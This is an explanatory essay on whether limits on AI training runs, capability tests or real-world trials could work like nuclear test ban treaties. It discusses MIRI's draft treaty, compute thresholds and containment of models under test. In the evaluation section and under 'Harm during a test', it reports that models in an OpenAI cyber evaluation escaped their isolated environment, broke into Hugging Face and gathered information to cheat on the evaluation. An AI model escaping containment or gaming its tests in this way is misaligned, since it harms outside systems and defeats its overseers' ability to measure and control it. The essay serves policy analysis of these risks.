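# Can Limits on Testing, Rather Than on Deployment, Govern Dangerous AI Capabilities?

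## What counts as a test of a weapon and of an AI model

A test ban forbids trying out a weapon or technology, whether or not it also forbids having or using it. The best-known test bans concern nuclear weapons. Since 1963, governments have concluded several treaties that restrict nuclear test explosions. Under these treaties, a state may keep its existing warheads but gives up some or all of the explosions it would use to develop new ones before they enter service.

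Rules for artificial intelligence mostly apply later, when a company offers a system to outside users. Kwon and Casper (2026) found this pattern in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which compared the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill in the US Congress. The bill provides for enforcement only once a system leaves the company. The two state laws cover use inside the company but leave key words such as "extensively" undefined. Under the EU's code of practice for the largest models, a company that signs must have a safety framework ready before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. By then the company may have been running the model on its own servers for some time, often with fewer safeguards than customers get.

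Rules on AI could apply before deployment, as the nuclear test treaties do for weapons. This is appealing if a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. But a test ban has to define what it prohibits, and "test" means different things for nuclear weapons and AI models.

### What a nuclear test explosion is for

Purpose distinguishes testing a nuclear bomb from using one, even when the explosions are physically alike. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) lists every American nuclear detonation from July 1945 to September 1992 except the two over Japan. It leaves those out because their purpose was to end a war rather than to prove a weapon, improve a design, study effects or check safety. The list therefore includes the plutonium device exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 but not Fat Man, the bomb of the same type exploded over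 Nagasaki on 9 August. Both had a yield (the energy of the explosion, given in tonnes or kilotonnes of TNT) of 21 kilotonnes.

Scientists set off the New Mexico explosion to find out whether a new design worked. According to Carr's *Introduction to U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2021), a briefing from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the scientists there had no doubts about their uranium bomb, Little Boy, and it was dropped on Hiroshima untested. They were unsure of Fat Man, whose explosives had to compress a plutonium core. If it had failed over Japan, the United States would have lost the element of surprise, and Japan might have recovered a large amount of plutonium.

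Design work came to dominate American testing. Of 1,149 detonations, the U.S. Department of Energy classifies 890 as weapons-related, 100 as studies of what explosions do to military equipment, 88 as safety experiments and 36 as trials of nuclear explosives for civilian uses such as excavation. The remaining 35 were joint tests with Britain or part of a programme on detecting underground explosions. Fetter (1992), in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, estimated that a new warhead design required six or more tests.

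Designers also needed to measure yield, because their calculations could be badly wrong. The Bravo test of 1954 released 15 megatonnes, which Carr describes as significantly more than predicted. The US Defense Department's list of reasons for testing, reproduced by the nuclear-risk non-profit NTI (2023), includes measuring yield as a separate item.

The reason for nuclear testing given most often in political debate is to confirm that old warheads still work, but few test explosions were for that purpose. Carr speaks of a handful. NTI adds that the United States never set off warheads to build up statistical confidence in its stockpile, and Fetter found only one case in which a test explosion revealed an unsuspected fault in a stockpiled weapon. Fetter also distinguishes reliability from confidence, which participants in the debate confuse. Reliability is how well the warheads perform, and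 enough tests would measure it to any accuracy. Confidence is what the people in charge believe about the warheads, and it can be too high or too low.

Countries can also use nuclear tests, or the threat of them, to send a message. Fetter argues that the nuclear powers other than the United States carried out their first tests as much to inform the world as to check their designs. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said it was dangerous even to contemplate this.

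Although an explosion is a very definite event, treaty drafters still had to settle what counts as one test. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits the yield of underground nuclear tests, counts several explosions as a single test if they occur within a tenth of a second and within a circle two kilometres across. This mattered in practice because 63 of the 1,054 American tests involved more than one explosion.

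### How developers make and use an AI model

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what output it produces for a given input. A training run is the computation that sets these numbers and so gives the model its abilities. Developers do not program these abilities by hand, and they often do not know beforehand which ones will appear.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, describes the stages of developing a model. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training, called post-training, adapts the model for particular uses. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a smaller set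 of chosen examples. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training software changes the weights to make high scores more likely. Reinforcement learning works especially well for mathematics and computer code, because a program can check the answer.

Inference is running a finished model to get outputs, without changing its weights. A chatbot performs inference every time a customer asks it a question. Recent models also use inference to work through a problem in steps before they answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent progress to post-training and extra computation at the time of use. A model's performance therefore depends partly on how much computation someone uses to run it.

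An evaluation measures what a model does under set conditions. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, distinguished two types. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause grave harm, such as breaking into networks or helping to make a biological weapon. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model is inclined to use its abilities to do harm. They recommended running both at regular intervals during training as well as before deployment. In practice, developers go back and forth between post-training and tests, which causes problems for any rule that treats them as separate.

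Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a model to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. A red-teamer might try a hundred ways of disguising a request that the model should refuse. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, treats red-teaming as separate from measuring a model's performance. A third activity, elicitation, uses better prompts, better tools or further training to bring out the best performance a model is capable of on a test. Without it, a low score may only reflect too little effort by the testers.

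Deployment means putting a model to use, either internally or through release. In internal deployment, only the developer's staff and systems use the model. Kwon and Casper point out that staff often work with versions that comply with any request, and that such models may have permission to alter the company's code or launch new training runs. Release lets outsiders use the model, either through a service the company controls and can shut down, or by downloading published weights, which the company cannot recall.

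### One evaluation, from task to score

A developer might want to know whether its model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but "would help" is too vague to test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends specifying the harmful outcome, the person who might pursue it, what that person already has, and the obstacle that the model might remove. In this example, the person is a non-expert with an internet connection, and the obstacle is knowing how to write a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus.

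The testers ask non-experts to write a protocol for the same task. Some can use the model, and the others only the internet. Specialists then judge whether each protocol is feasible, and the score is the difference between the groups. CSIS reports that in one such study, people with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol.

Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 does not mean 4.7 times as many people succeeded. To use hypothetical starting rates, if 10 in 100 people succeed with the internet alone, their odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives about 0.52, which corresponds to 34 successes in 100 with the model. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the same result would mean 82 in 100 with the model. Someone then has to judge whether an increase of that size is too much, because a score alone can't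 determine that.

This procedure does not change the model's weights. The participants only use the model, and CSIS notes that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the user's skill. The same model could therefore appear safe when tested with unskilled participants but dangerous when tested with practised ones. Simpler tests that run without human participants also lack a settled method. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

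A written protocol also doesn't show that its author could carry it out. In another trial, 153 participants did laboratory work, some of them with help from mid-2025 models, and the models made no significant difference to whether participants completed the stages of the work. The two results are compatible because the written test measured knowledge, while the laboratory trial also depended on manual skill, materials and trying again after repeated failure. The laboratory trial is better evidence about real danger, at least for the models it used, but running such a trial also brings people closer to doing the dangerous work itself.

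The gap between measuring an ability and using it is much narrower for computer attacks. In a typical test, the model tries to break into a simulated network closed off from the internet, which is the same sort of activity as attacking a real network. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

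### Four things a rule could restrict

A rule meant to prevent harm from a dangerous capability could apply to developing it, measuring it, trying it in the real world, or releasing it.

| What the rule restricts | Nuclear weapon | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Making the capability | Producing plutonium or enriched uranium; designing and building the device | Pre-training and further training |
| Measuring it | Taking readings at a test explosion; laboratory experiments; computer simulation | Dangerous-capability evaluations and red-teaming in an isolated environment |
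| Trying it against the real world | Setting off the complete device | Letting the model act on live networks, the public or a working laboratory |
| Releasing it | Putting the warhead into service | Opening the model to customers or publishing its weights |

Internal deployment has no row of its own because it can fall under more than one. A model used internally can act on the real world by changing code that the company's live services depend on, or help make the next capability by launching training runs, and a rule about release covers neither activity.

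A nuclear test explosion advances a weapon's design, measures its performance and tries it out in the real world, so a ban on test explosions interferes with all three. With AI, developing a model, measuring its capabilities and trying it out in the real world are separate activities, which can happen months apart and in different organisations. A "nuclear test ban for AI" could therefore mean at least three things.

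A limit on AI testing could mean a limit on training runs, if nuclear tests matter because they lead to better weapons. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that both technologies also depend on finite physical inputs, fissile material in one case and advanced chips in the other. But they think the similarity is limited, because a reactor can produce electricity without the steps specific to bomb-making, whereas a model that helps chemists find medicines may also help someone make a neurotoxin. So a ban on nuclear explosions doesn't restrict nuclear power, but a limit on large training runs would hold back work on medicines as well as poisons.

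A limit on AI testing could mean a limit on evaluations, which is the natural reading of "test". But an evaluation usually consists of running inference on a model that already has whatever abilities the testers are looking for. Warhead designers who can't carry out a test explosion lose a means of getting their design to work. It is much less clear what AI developers lose if they can't run an evaluation, apart from knowledge of what they have made.

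A limit on testing could also mean a limit on real-world trials, such as letting a model act on computers whose owners have not agreed to it. These trials are perhaps the closest match to a test explosion, since both have real effects that may reach people who had no part in the test. But models in ordinary commercial use also act on the real world, so the rule would need some way to distinguish trials from commercial use.

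People hold three positions on these choices. Some want to cap or forbid the training computation that gives a model dangerous abilities, before anyone can measure or use them. Others would let training continue but restrict the evaluations and trials that bring out a dangerous ability or put it into action. A third group wants to require developers to test for dangerous abilities, and to limit who may use the model based on the results.

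## The case for limiting training runs the way treaties limit nuclear tests

People who want to cap training computation argue that a large training run plays the same role in AI development as a test explosion does in weapons development. Both are expensive and noticeable to outsiders, and a developer needs one to gain a new capability. A run's size is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. OpenAI used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train GPT-2 and ten thousand times as many for GPT-4, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). If that growth continued, a run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and draw five gigawatts, making it about as hard to conceal as a large power station.

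A developer may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run it on a few, as Barnett pointed out in *The Closing Window* (2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also save many copies during training, and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. A state that has tested a warhead must still produce plutonium or enriched uranium for each further one, whereas a developer can copy a dangerous model for almost nothing. So the argument for stepping in early is, if anything, stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons.

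Inspectors can check a training run's computation before it begins, because developers plan it in advance. Limiting dangerous abilities directly would make more sense, as MIRI agrees in a post explaining its choice of thresholds, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and by the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the model exists. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes a similar case for domestic law. Lawmakers have to pick out the models that deserve attention, and more capable models are more likely to have dangerous abilities that no one has yet observed.

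### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI turned this argument into a treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to build such a system safely, and they would halt progress towards it for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and both would have a veto. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, but company leaders have since made their own commitments on a slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses those commitments.

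The central rule depends on how much computation a run uses.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, written approval, approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions |

The draft counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training but not inference, so people could go on using the models they already have.

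A developer planning a run in the middle band would hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and would have to approve the run in writing. If the model began to show worrying abilities, the coalition's technical body could order a pause. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thirty days of silence from the inspecting agency counts as approval. The November text has no such provision, so either country could block a run by withholding its signature.

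Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident. Sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take a week to reach that threshold and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Any larger cluster would have to be monitored. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added a memory limit to the definition of a cluster, because an evader might otherwise split a run among many small clusters.

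These figures somewhat weaken the claim that a training run is conspicuous. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars. At the same assumed speed, a thousand H100s would finish it in about twelve days. MIRI acknowledges that such a run is much less noticeable than one of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips. Runs far above the limit therefore most closely resemble a nuclear explosion, and nearer the limit the draft depends on knowing where the chips are.

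The technical body could make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other work that its director considers safe. Some of these exceptions could allow training runs above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The draft includes them because a general limit on computation would hold back useful models along with dangerous ones, but it leaves much to the director's judgement and to the two vetoes.

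Unlike the nuclear test treaties, the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on improving the design and manufacture of AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. Inspectors could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about making nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. They also admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. In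 *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk given while the draft was in progress, Scher (2025) called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

Anyone could still test models under these limits. The technical body could require evaluations of any model a developer had declared and trained within the limits, and its own officials would run them at monitored sites. They would try to learn how much capability a given amount of computation now produces, and whether new ways of prompting had made an old model more capable than its earlier scores suggested. Bad results could lead the coalition to lower the thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union shared the measurements their missiles transmitted during flight tests. The draft thus treats training runs like nuclear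 explosions and evaluations like instrument readings, forbidding large runs and making more use of evaluations.

### Computation and yield as measures of danger

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotonnes, as a precedent for the cap itself. They think it at least somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads for destroying cities. They caution that although states have agreed to comparable rules before, it doesn't follow that the proposed cap would work.

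Limits on yield and limits on FLOP have much in common. Each replaces a judgement about danger with a number, so the parties don't have to argue over what words like "advanced" mean. Each number is also only a rough guide to danger. Yield leaves out how accurately a missile can deliver the warhead, and FLOP leaves out the quality of the training data and what the developer is training the model to do. Both limits are also well below levels already reached. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017) describes the Soviet Union's largest bomb, which had a yield of about 50,000 kilotonnes, more than 300 times the later limit. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the computation that the draft would allow.

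But a 150-kilotonne explosion releases as much energy now as it did in 1974, while the same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year because researchers find better algorithms and data. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

The effect compounds, so if the computation required falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes C operations today will take C / r^t after t years. Suppose some dangerous ability needs 2 × 10^25 FLOP when the agreement begins, or 20 times the limit. At a factor of 3 a year, a developer could reach it with a training run within the limit after about 2.7 years. At a factor of 60, it would take about nine months. Clusters small enough to escape monitoring would become more useful at the same rate. At a factor of 3, the monitoring threshold would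 have to fall from sixteen H100s to fewer than two after two years to keep the original level of assurance. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

The draft allows for this decay by setting the limit low enough to leave a margin. The list of approved techniques is meant to keep new algorithms out of the larger lawful runs, and evaluations would show whether models were improving anyway. In an emergency the director could lower the thresholds at once for thirty days, after which the United States and China would have to agree to keep the change. These measures delay the effects of the decay, but only the restrictions on research address its cause. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) supports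 treating research separately, since it found that only very tight caps on computation would dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms.

A cap on training runs works only as long as the ban on research holds, and Scher considers that ban hard to verify. This is a serious departure from the nuclear model. The 1974 treaty could leave weapons scientists free to do their calculations, because no calculation could change how powerful a 150-kilotonne explosion was.

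Developers can also get round a cap without discovering anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one and so needs much less computation. It also notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used in pre-training. For a model pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP, 1 per cent is 10^23, which is the draft's limit on further training. Much of current fine-tuning would therefore remain lawful, although the larger jobs would need approval.

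### Models already over the limit

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many of them are public. The 10^24 limit is also far stricter than current law. A reader of MIRI's post pointed out that the EU's AI Act sets its threshold for models with systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP can therefore seem pointless, because such models already exist, and politically hopeless, because regulators do not yet count them as advanced.

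Scher and colleagues reply that arms control has often set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required its parties to scrap dozens of large warships, and START I led the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than four thousand warheads each. Their draft would require less. It would leave existing models in use because, as of August 2025, running them did not seem likely to bring superintelligence much closer.

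That judgement is less secure now that leading developers have given their models a growing share of AI research. Barnett warned in August 2026 that a model able to automate such research could produce rapid progress in algorithms through inference alone. If governments wait until such models are in wide use, they will have to control who runs them as well as who trains new ones, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult. The objection that we have already passed the limit is therefore weak against a cap adopted in 2025 but grows stronger with each year of delay.

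### Ability gained when a model runs

A cap on training does not limit the computation people use to run a model, and more computation at that stage can make a model more capable. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts. Someone who runs it a hundred times and can recognise a correct answer has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, of finding one. A warhead does not become more powerful when its owner devotes more resources to using it, so the 1974 treaty did not have this problem.

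*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing legal thresholds it compared attaches any duty to inference. In its hypothetical example, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24, the draft's limit, in a model that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. In this way, a lawful model could end up with an unlawful model's abilities.

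Barnett answers that dangerous amounts of inference may themselves need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. This may well be true of the most demanding uses, but it is less reassuring for tasks that need only a few hundred attempts. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan could fail if AI comes to depend less on large training runs.

### States that want a lead

Some opponents think a cap would help a rival. NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute, argues that China favours arms control on AI because it is behind and intends to cheat, while American companies would obey the rules. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, worries instead that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and would have the United States threaten to restrict trade to get an agreement. A freeze can look like a loss to both sides, because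 the leader gives up the chance to pull further ahead and the follower gives up the chance to catch up.

Scher replies that nuclear weapons give a state an advantage over its opponents, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including the people who built it, so winning the race would be worth nothing. If leaders believed this, they would have much less reason to cheat on an AI agreement than on a nuclear one. But a government that trusts its own engineers to keep control of a superintelligence will see it much as governments in the 1940s saw the bomb. Even a government that fears superintelligence may want somewhat better AI for its army and its economy, and the cap would rule out much of that too. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese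 company would catch up in about six months, which is why they insist on mutual inspection. Barnett adds that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite deep mistrust.

### Critics of the nuclear analogy

Several writers reject the comparison with nuclear weapons altogether. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The most concrete objection is about who builds AI. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. As McNamara (2024) observed in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial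 Intelligence*, governments tightly control nuclear weapons but have much less control over the companies that lead in AI, and the US government hesitates to regulate firms whose success it wants for military reasons.

Diffusion weakens the case for a training cap less than it might seem to, because many companies can make a model but far fewer have the chips to train one at the frontier. Klyman and Piliero themselves consider computing power the one aspect of AI that governments can control, and note that the United States and China hold more than two-thirds of the world's supply. They would prefer lighter controls than a cap, such as having states announce large training runs in advance, as the American and Soviet navies agreed to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres at sea. They disagree with MIRI partly about how dangerous the next models will be, which the nuclear analogy can't settle.

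The commercial objection is harder to answer. Almost nobody made money from nuclear test explosions, whereas a cap on training would stop companies from making products that people want to buy. Scher grants this, and compares the market for the ozone-depleting chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned, about $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. Although the size of a market and the value of a company are different measures, the AI industry clearly has more to lose than the chemical industry did.

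Klyman and Piliero argue that AI lacks nuclear technology's clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* replies that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line lay, and that states settled it by negotiation. States could negotiate a line for AI too, but they would have less evidence to base it on, because a company that trains a model with more than 10^24 FLOP may only be making a better coding assistant.

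## The case for restricting dangerous-capability tests themselves

MIRI's draft would ban large training runs and make more use of evaluations. But evaluations may themselves be dangerous. Testers who try hard to bring out an ability may create it, their methods and results may help other people, and a model may do damage while they test it. Someone who accepts these worries could favor banning certain tests, licensing testers, keeping methods and results secret, or setting rules for containment, the barriers that keep a model under test from affecting anything outside the test.

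### Who proposes what

An outright ban on dangerous-capability tests has almost no named advocates. The closest argument, from online debates among people who work on AI safety, is that if lawmakers already accepted that AI was dangerous, nobody would need a demonstration, and it would be best not to tinker with anything dangerous at all. Since many lawmakers don't accept that AI is dangerous, the argument ends up as a defence of evaluations.

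A licence would let only approved testers look for dangerous abilities. Full licensing schemes are rare, but governments and companies have tried or proposed parts of one. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported in September that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's government testing body did. The reason Stan quotes, "because they're American companies", is more about control over the models than any danger in testing them. The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Some companies also run trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users abilities that the public can't get. The German broadcaster DW reported on a letter urging governments to speed up the expansion of these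 programmes to help people who defend computer networks. A company could vet testers in the same way.

Containment rules have by far the most support. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on models capable of cyberattacks. They want anyone developing or testing such models to adopt stringent containment at once, isolate the models from outside networks at first, and accept independent oversight (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). They also want an international body to set the standards and keep a register of serious incidents. The letter recommends "airgapping", or disconnecting the test machines from the internet (The Canadian Press, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*, 2026). Six companies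 had signed a voluntary accord at the White House a month earlier, but the scientists consider it insufficient. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, similarly argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases.

Support for secrecy is more tentative. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists some work on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to just testing for them, could be sensitive to share. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, go further and call classifying AI research a sound policy, though they are concerned with algorithms in general and don't single out test results.

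### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters an organism's genes in ways that may enhance their function. The controversial kind makes a pathogen deadlier, easier to transmit or able to infect new hosts. Influenza B, for example, infects only humans and harbour seals. If a virologist introduced a mutation that let it infect rabbits, they would learn which part of its genome determines which hosts it can infect. That could help researchers develop drugs or detect a dangerous strain early, but the laboratory would then contain a virus that did not exist before. Researchers working on H5N1 bird flu paused such experiments for about a year in 2012, and the US government later suspended funding for some of this research.

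The argument about AI is that a thorough test is riskier than a careless one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes most AI risk evaluations as biased toward underestimating the worst case. Conscientious testers respond with more elicitation, and may also remove the training that makes the model refuse. The more they do, the more the final score depends on their own work. They may end up with a model that can do something dangerous that the original could not, and someone could then steal or misuse it.

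Whether this is right depends on what counts as a new function. Virologists can compare an altered virus with the natural strain, but an AI model has no equivalent baseline. Suppose a model solves 2 per cent of a set of hacking tasks with a plain prompt, 20 per cent with better tools, and 60 per cent after further training on similar tasks. If the weights are public and the extra training is cheap, an attacker could reach 60 per cent too, so the testers have measured a danger that already existed. If the weights are secret and well guarded, no attacker could do the same, and the testers have made the first model with that ability, which could count as gain-of-function research.

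*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) offers a possible baseline by defining harmful capability uplift as the advantage a determined user gains from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. A regulator could say that a test creates a new function if it increases this advantage for anyone. But a rule that relied on this measure today would have little data behind it, because the paper found few studies that measure uplift and criticises those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods.

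A list of forbidden functions would be hard to write as well. The list for pathogens is short, and nobody needs a more contagious flu for ordinary purposes. But in computer security, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that attackers can exploit the same flaws that defenders can patch. Forbidding tests of flaw-finding would hold back both groups. People in the online debates have suggested reserving the term for abilities that no reasonable person would want a model to have, such as telling whether it is in real use. That would leave out some of the most worrying abilities, such as improving AI, which many developers want.

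The methods testers use also differ in what they leave behind.

| What the testers do | What they change | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the prompt | The input | A prompt that others can reuse on the same model |
| Add tools or allow more attempts | The software around the model | Software that others may be able to use with other models |
| Fine-tune the model to stop refusing | The weights, usually without adding much knowledge | A copy that complies with dangerous requests |
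| Train the model further on the dangerous task | The weights | A more capable model |

A rule could restrict only tests that change a model's weights, since it is clear whether the weights have changed, but this would match the danger only roughly. Removing refusals changes the weights but mostly uncovers abilities the model already had, while tools and repeated attempts can add a good deal of ability without changing any weights. The comparison with gain-of-function research is most convincing for further training on the dangerous task, and a regulator could require permission for that alone. But attackers with an open model can still train it further, so testers who are not allowed to do the same will underestimate what attackers can achieve.

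A larger problem with the comparison to gain-of-function research is that the virologist's experiment creates the altered virus, while an AI evaluation tests a model that already exists. Companies train models to write software and answer questions about biology because customers want this, and the models gain dangerous abilities along with the useful ones. Most of the danger that people fear from gain-of-function experiments, the creation of a new harmful capability, therefore arises in AI during training, before any tester sees the model.

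Biosecurity specialists have argued for decades about dual-use research, which could either help or harm, and they have generally asked for more testing of AI. Drawing on that experience, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, recommended evaluating models for pandemic-level risks before deployment, so that there is time to add safeguards. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) would make such evaluations compulsory for advanced biological models, and might extend them to models that can run laboratory experiments by themselves. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu argues that AI's abilities constantly surprise people, and that we should guard against the worst case even without knowing when it might happen. Researchers in that article favour restricting the dangerous biological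 data used to train models. Even if a test is required, there is still the question of how far testers should go, and a laboratory could reasonably need approval before training a model on pathogen data just to see how dangerous it becomes.

### Test results and tasks as a guide for others

Even a test that leaves the model unchanged produces information, and some of it may be hazardous. Mark and Scher give an example from early nuclear physics. In February 1940 scientists outside Germany, perhaps beginning with Leo Szilard, started to withhold papers that might help a German bomb project. Probably the most important paper reported how many neutrons carbon absorbs, which indicated that graphite would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got the wrong answer, an error the paper might have corrected if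 it had been published. They turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it.

A published evaluation could help an attacker in a similar way. A would-be attacker can learn from the virus-protocol study that CSIS described, for example, that a frontier model is worth consulting at that step. A prompt that gets past a model's refusals is even more useful, because anyone can copy it. A transcript of a successful test may contain the dangerous instructions themselves.

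Developers can also use test tasks to train the capabilities being tested. For example, a test might contain a thousand exercises in breaking into a simulated network, with a program that checks whether the model has reached a protected file. A developer who wants a better hacking model can use the same exercises and scoring program for reinforcement learning. Publishing test material online can also strengthen these capabilities by accident, since the material may end up in the training data of later models.

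Secrecy helps more when a finding is hard for others to reach on their own. The graphite measurement was difficult, and one capable team got it wrong. Someone with a public model can often repeat a simple prompting test in an afternoon, so withholding the score gains very little time. Nuclear secrecy also benefited because officials could recognise sensitive numbers and designs fairly easily, and anyone who learned them still needed large facilities to build a bomb. The case for secrecy is stronger for transcripts, elicitation methods that took months of work, and test tasks than it is for scores. Testers already have a reason to keep tasks private, because a score means little if the model saw the answers in training. They can still publish the main finding, such as that a model helps non-experts with virus protocols, without releasing the protocols.

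### Harm during a test

Hacking tests are the most likely to do direct damage, especially when testers remove a model's safeguards to measure its full ability. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Without safeguards, outsiders who never agreed to take part are protected mainly by the model's isolation. This risk is a good argument for strict containment but a weaker one for banning the tests, because the developer would still have the same model.

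Not everyone thinks the escapes justify new institutions. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter. According to Reuters, he thinks the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not a threat to human existence. Someone with that view could still want containment standards, which are a common remedy for engineering failures. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach steers regulators toward the wrong fixes.

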